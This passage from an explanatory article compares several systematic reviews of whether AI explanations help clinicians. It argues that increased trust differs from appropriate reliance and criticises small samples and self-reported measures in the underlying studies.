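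If reviewers count any rise as positive, they will instead overstate how often the aids help, because a useless aid would appear to help in about half of all studies by chance. If a study measured four unrelated outcomes, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them improved. Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would further raise the share of positive studies.

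A meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes and gives more weight to precise results, avoids some of these problems. The reviewers decided against one because the studies differed too much in their images, specialties, explanations and outcomes. They were probably right, but the same differences make a count hard to interpret. They acknowledge that their summary involves judgement, that others might classify borderline results differently, and that readers should be cautious about comparing methods across studies.

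### More trust is not better reliance

In an earlier review, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined whether explanations change clinicians' trust in AI. They searched two databases in March 2023, screened 778 papers and included ten. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In their discussion, the reviewers describe one of the three studies that found no effect as inconclusive. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

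Not all five positive studies tested whether seeing an explanation increases trust. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them. This is a correlation between two attitudes, and physicians who already like AI may answer both questions favourably. Another study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

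A study can also find more accurate diagnosis but no change in trust. Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations. Rosenbacke and colleagues count the study as showing no effect on trust, but the non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately with the annotations (p = 0.042).

An invented example shows how trust and appropriate reliance can differ. A model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians accept 70% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, which means 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. One explanation persuades them to accept 85% of both kinds, or 68 right answers and 17 wrong ones, but doesn't help them tell the two apart. A second explanation does, and they accept 64 right answers and six wrong ones. Because they still accept 70 answers in total, a study that measured trust by overall acceptance would find that the second explanation had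 no effect.

Only two of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed covered counterfactuals and similar cases. Naiseh's team conducted both and found that prescribers were no better at recognising incorrect AI recommendations when they had explanations.

The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports a similar problem. Clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, and they often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. That is useful when a hospital is choosing software, but a doctor who rightly trusts a system that is correct 90% of the time may still not know which patients it is wrong about.

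### What researchers choose to measure

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of explanations in healthcare, covering images, patient records and other data. They searched in May 2024 and excluded studies that used simulated models or whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. The second criterion would exclude GANterfactual. Unlike the 2026 review, theirs counts counterfactuals (eight studies) separately from example-based explanations (14 studies). Scores or highlights for important features appeared in 58 studies.

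Most studies of counterfactuals or examples combined them with other explanations. Only two used counterfactuals alone, and three used examples alone. If clinicians do better with a screen that shows a counterfactual, a heat map and a chart, researchers cannot tell which of the three helped.

About 30 of the 82 studies measured trust, but only two covered reliance, which the review defines as willingness to give the machine control of a task. One asked clinicians to rate their willingness, and the other discussed it in interviews. Neither method shows how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The review counts changes in people's decisions after an explanation separately, so more than two studies may have recorded such changes. Of the 33 studies that covered understanding, 17 had a similar weakness because they relied only on participants' self-reports.

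Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider these samples "too small to draw meaningful conclusions" and recommend thorough interviews when researchers can recruit only a few clinicians. They did not try to determine which explanations work best, so their review is not evidence for or against the preference for example-based methods in the 2026 review.

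All three reviews find that the studies vary widely in method, that many are small or otherwise weak, and that researchers often rely on clinicians' own ratings. Their agreement is not entirely independent, because some studies appear in more than one review. The 2024 and 2026 reviews, for instance, both include Kumar and colleagues' ten-physician study of brain-tumour diagnosis. These two reviews also warn that explanations can lead clinicians to accept wrong answers. The 2026 review recommends large trials at several hospitals that deliberately include wrong model outputs and measure whether clinicians detect them.
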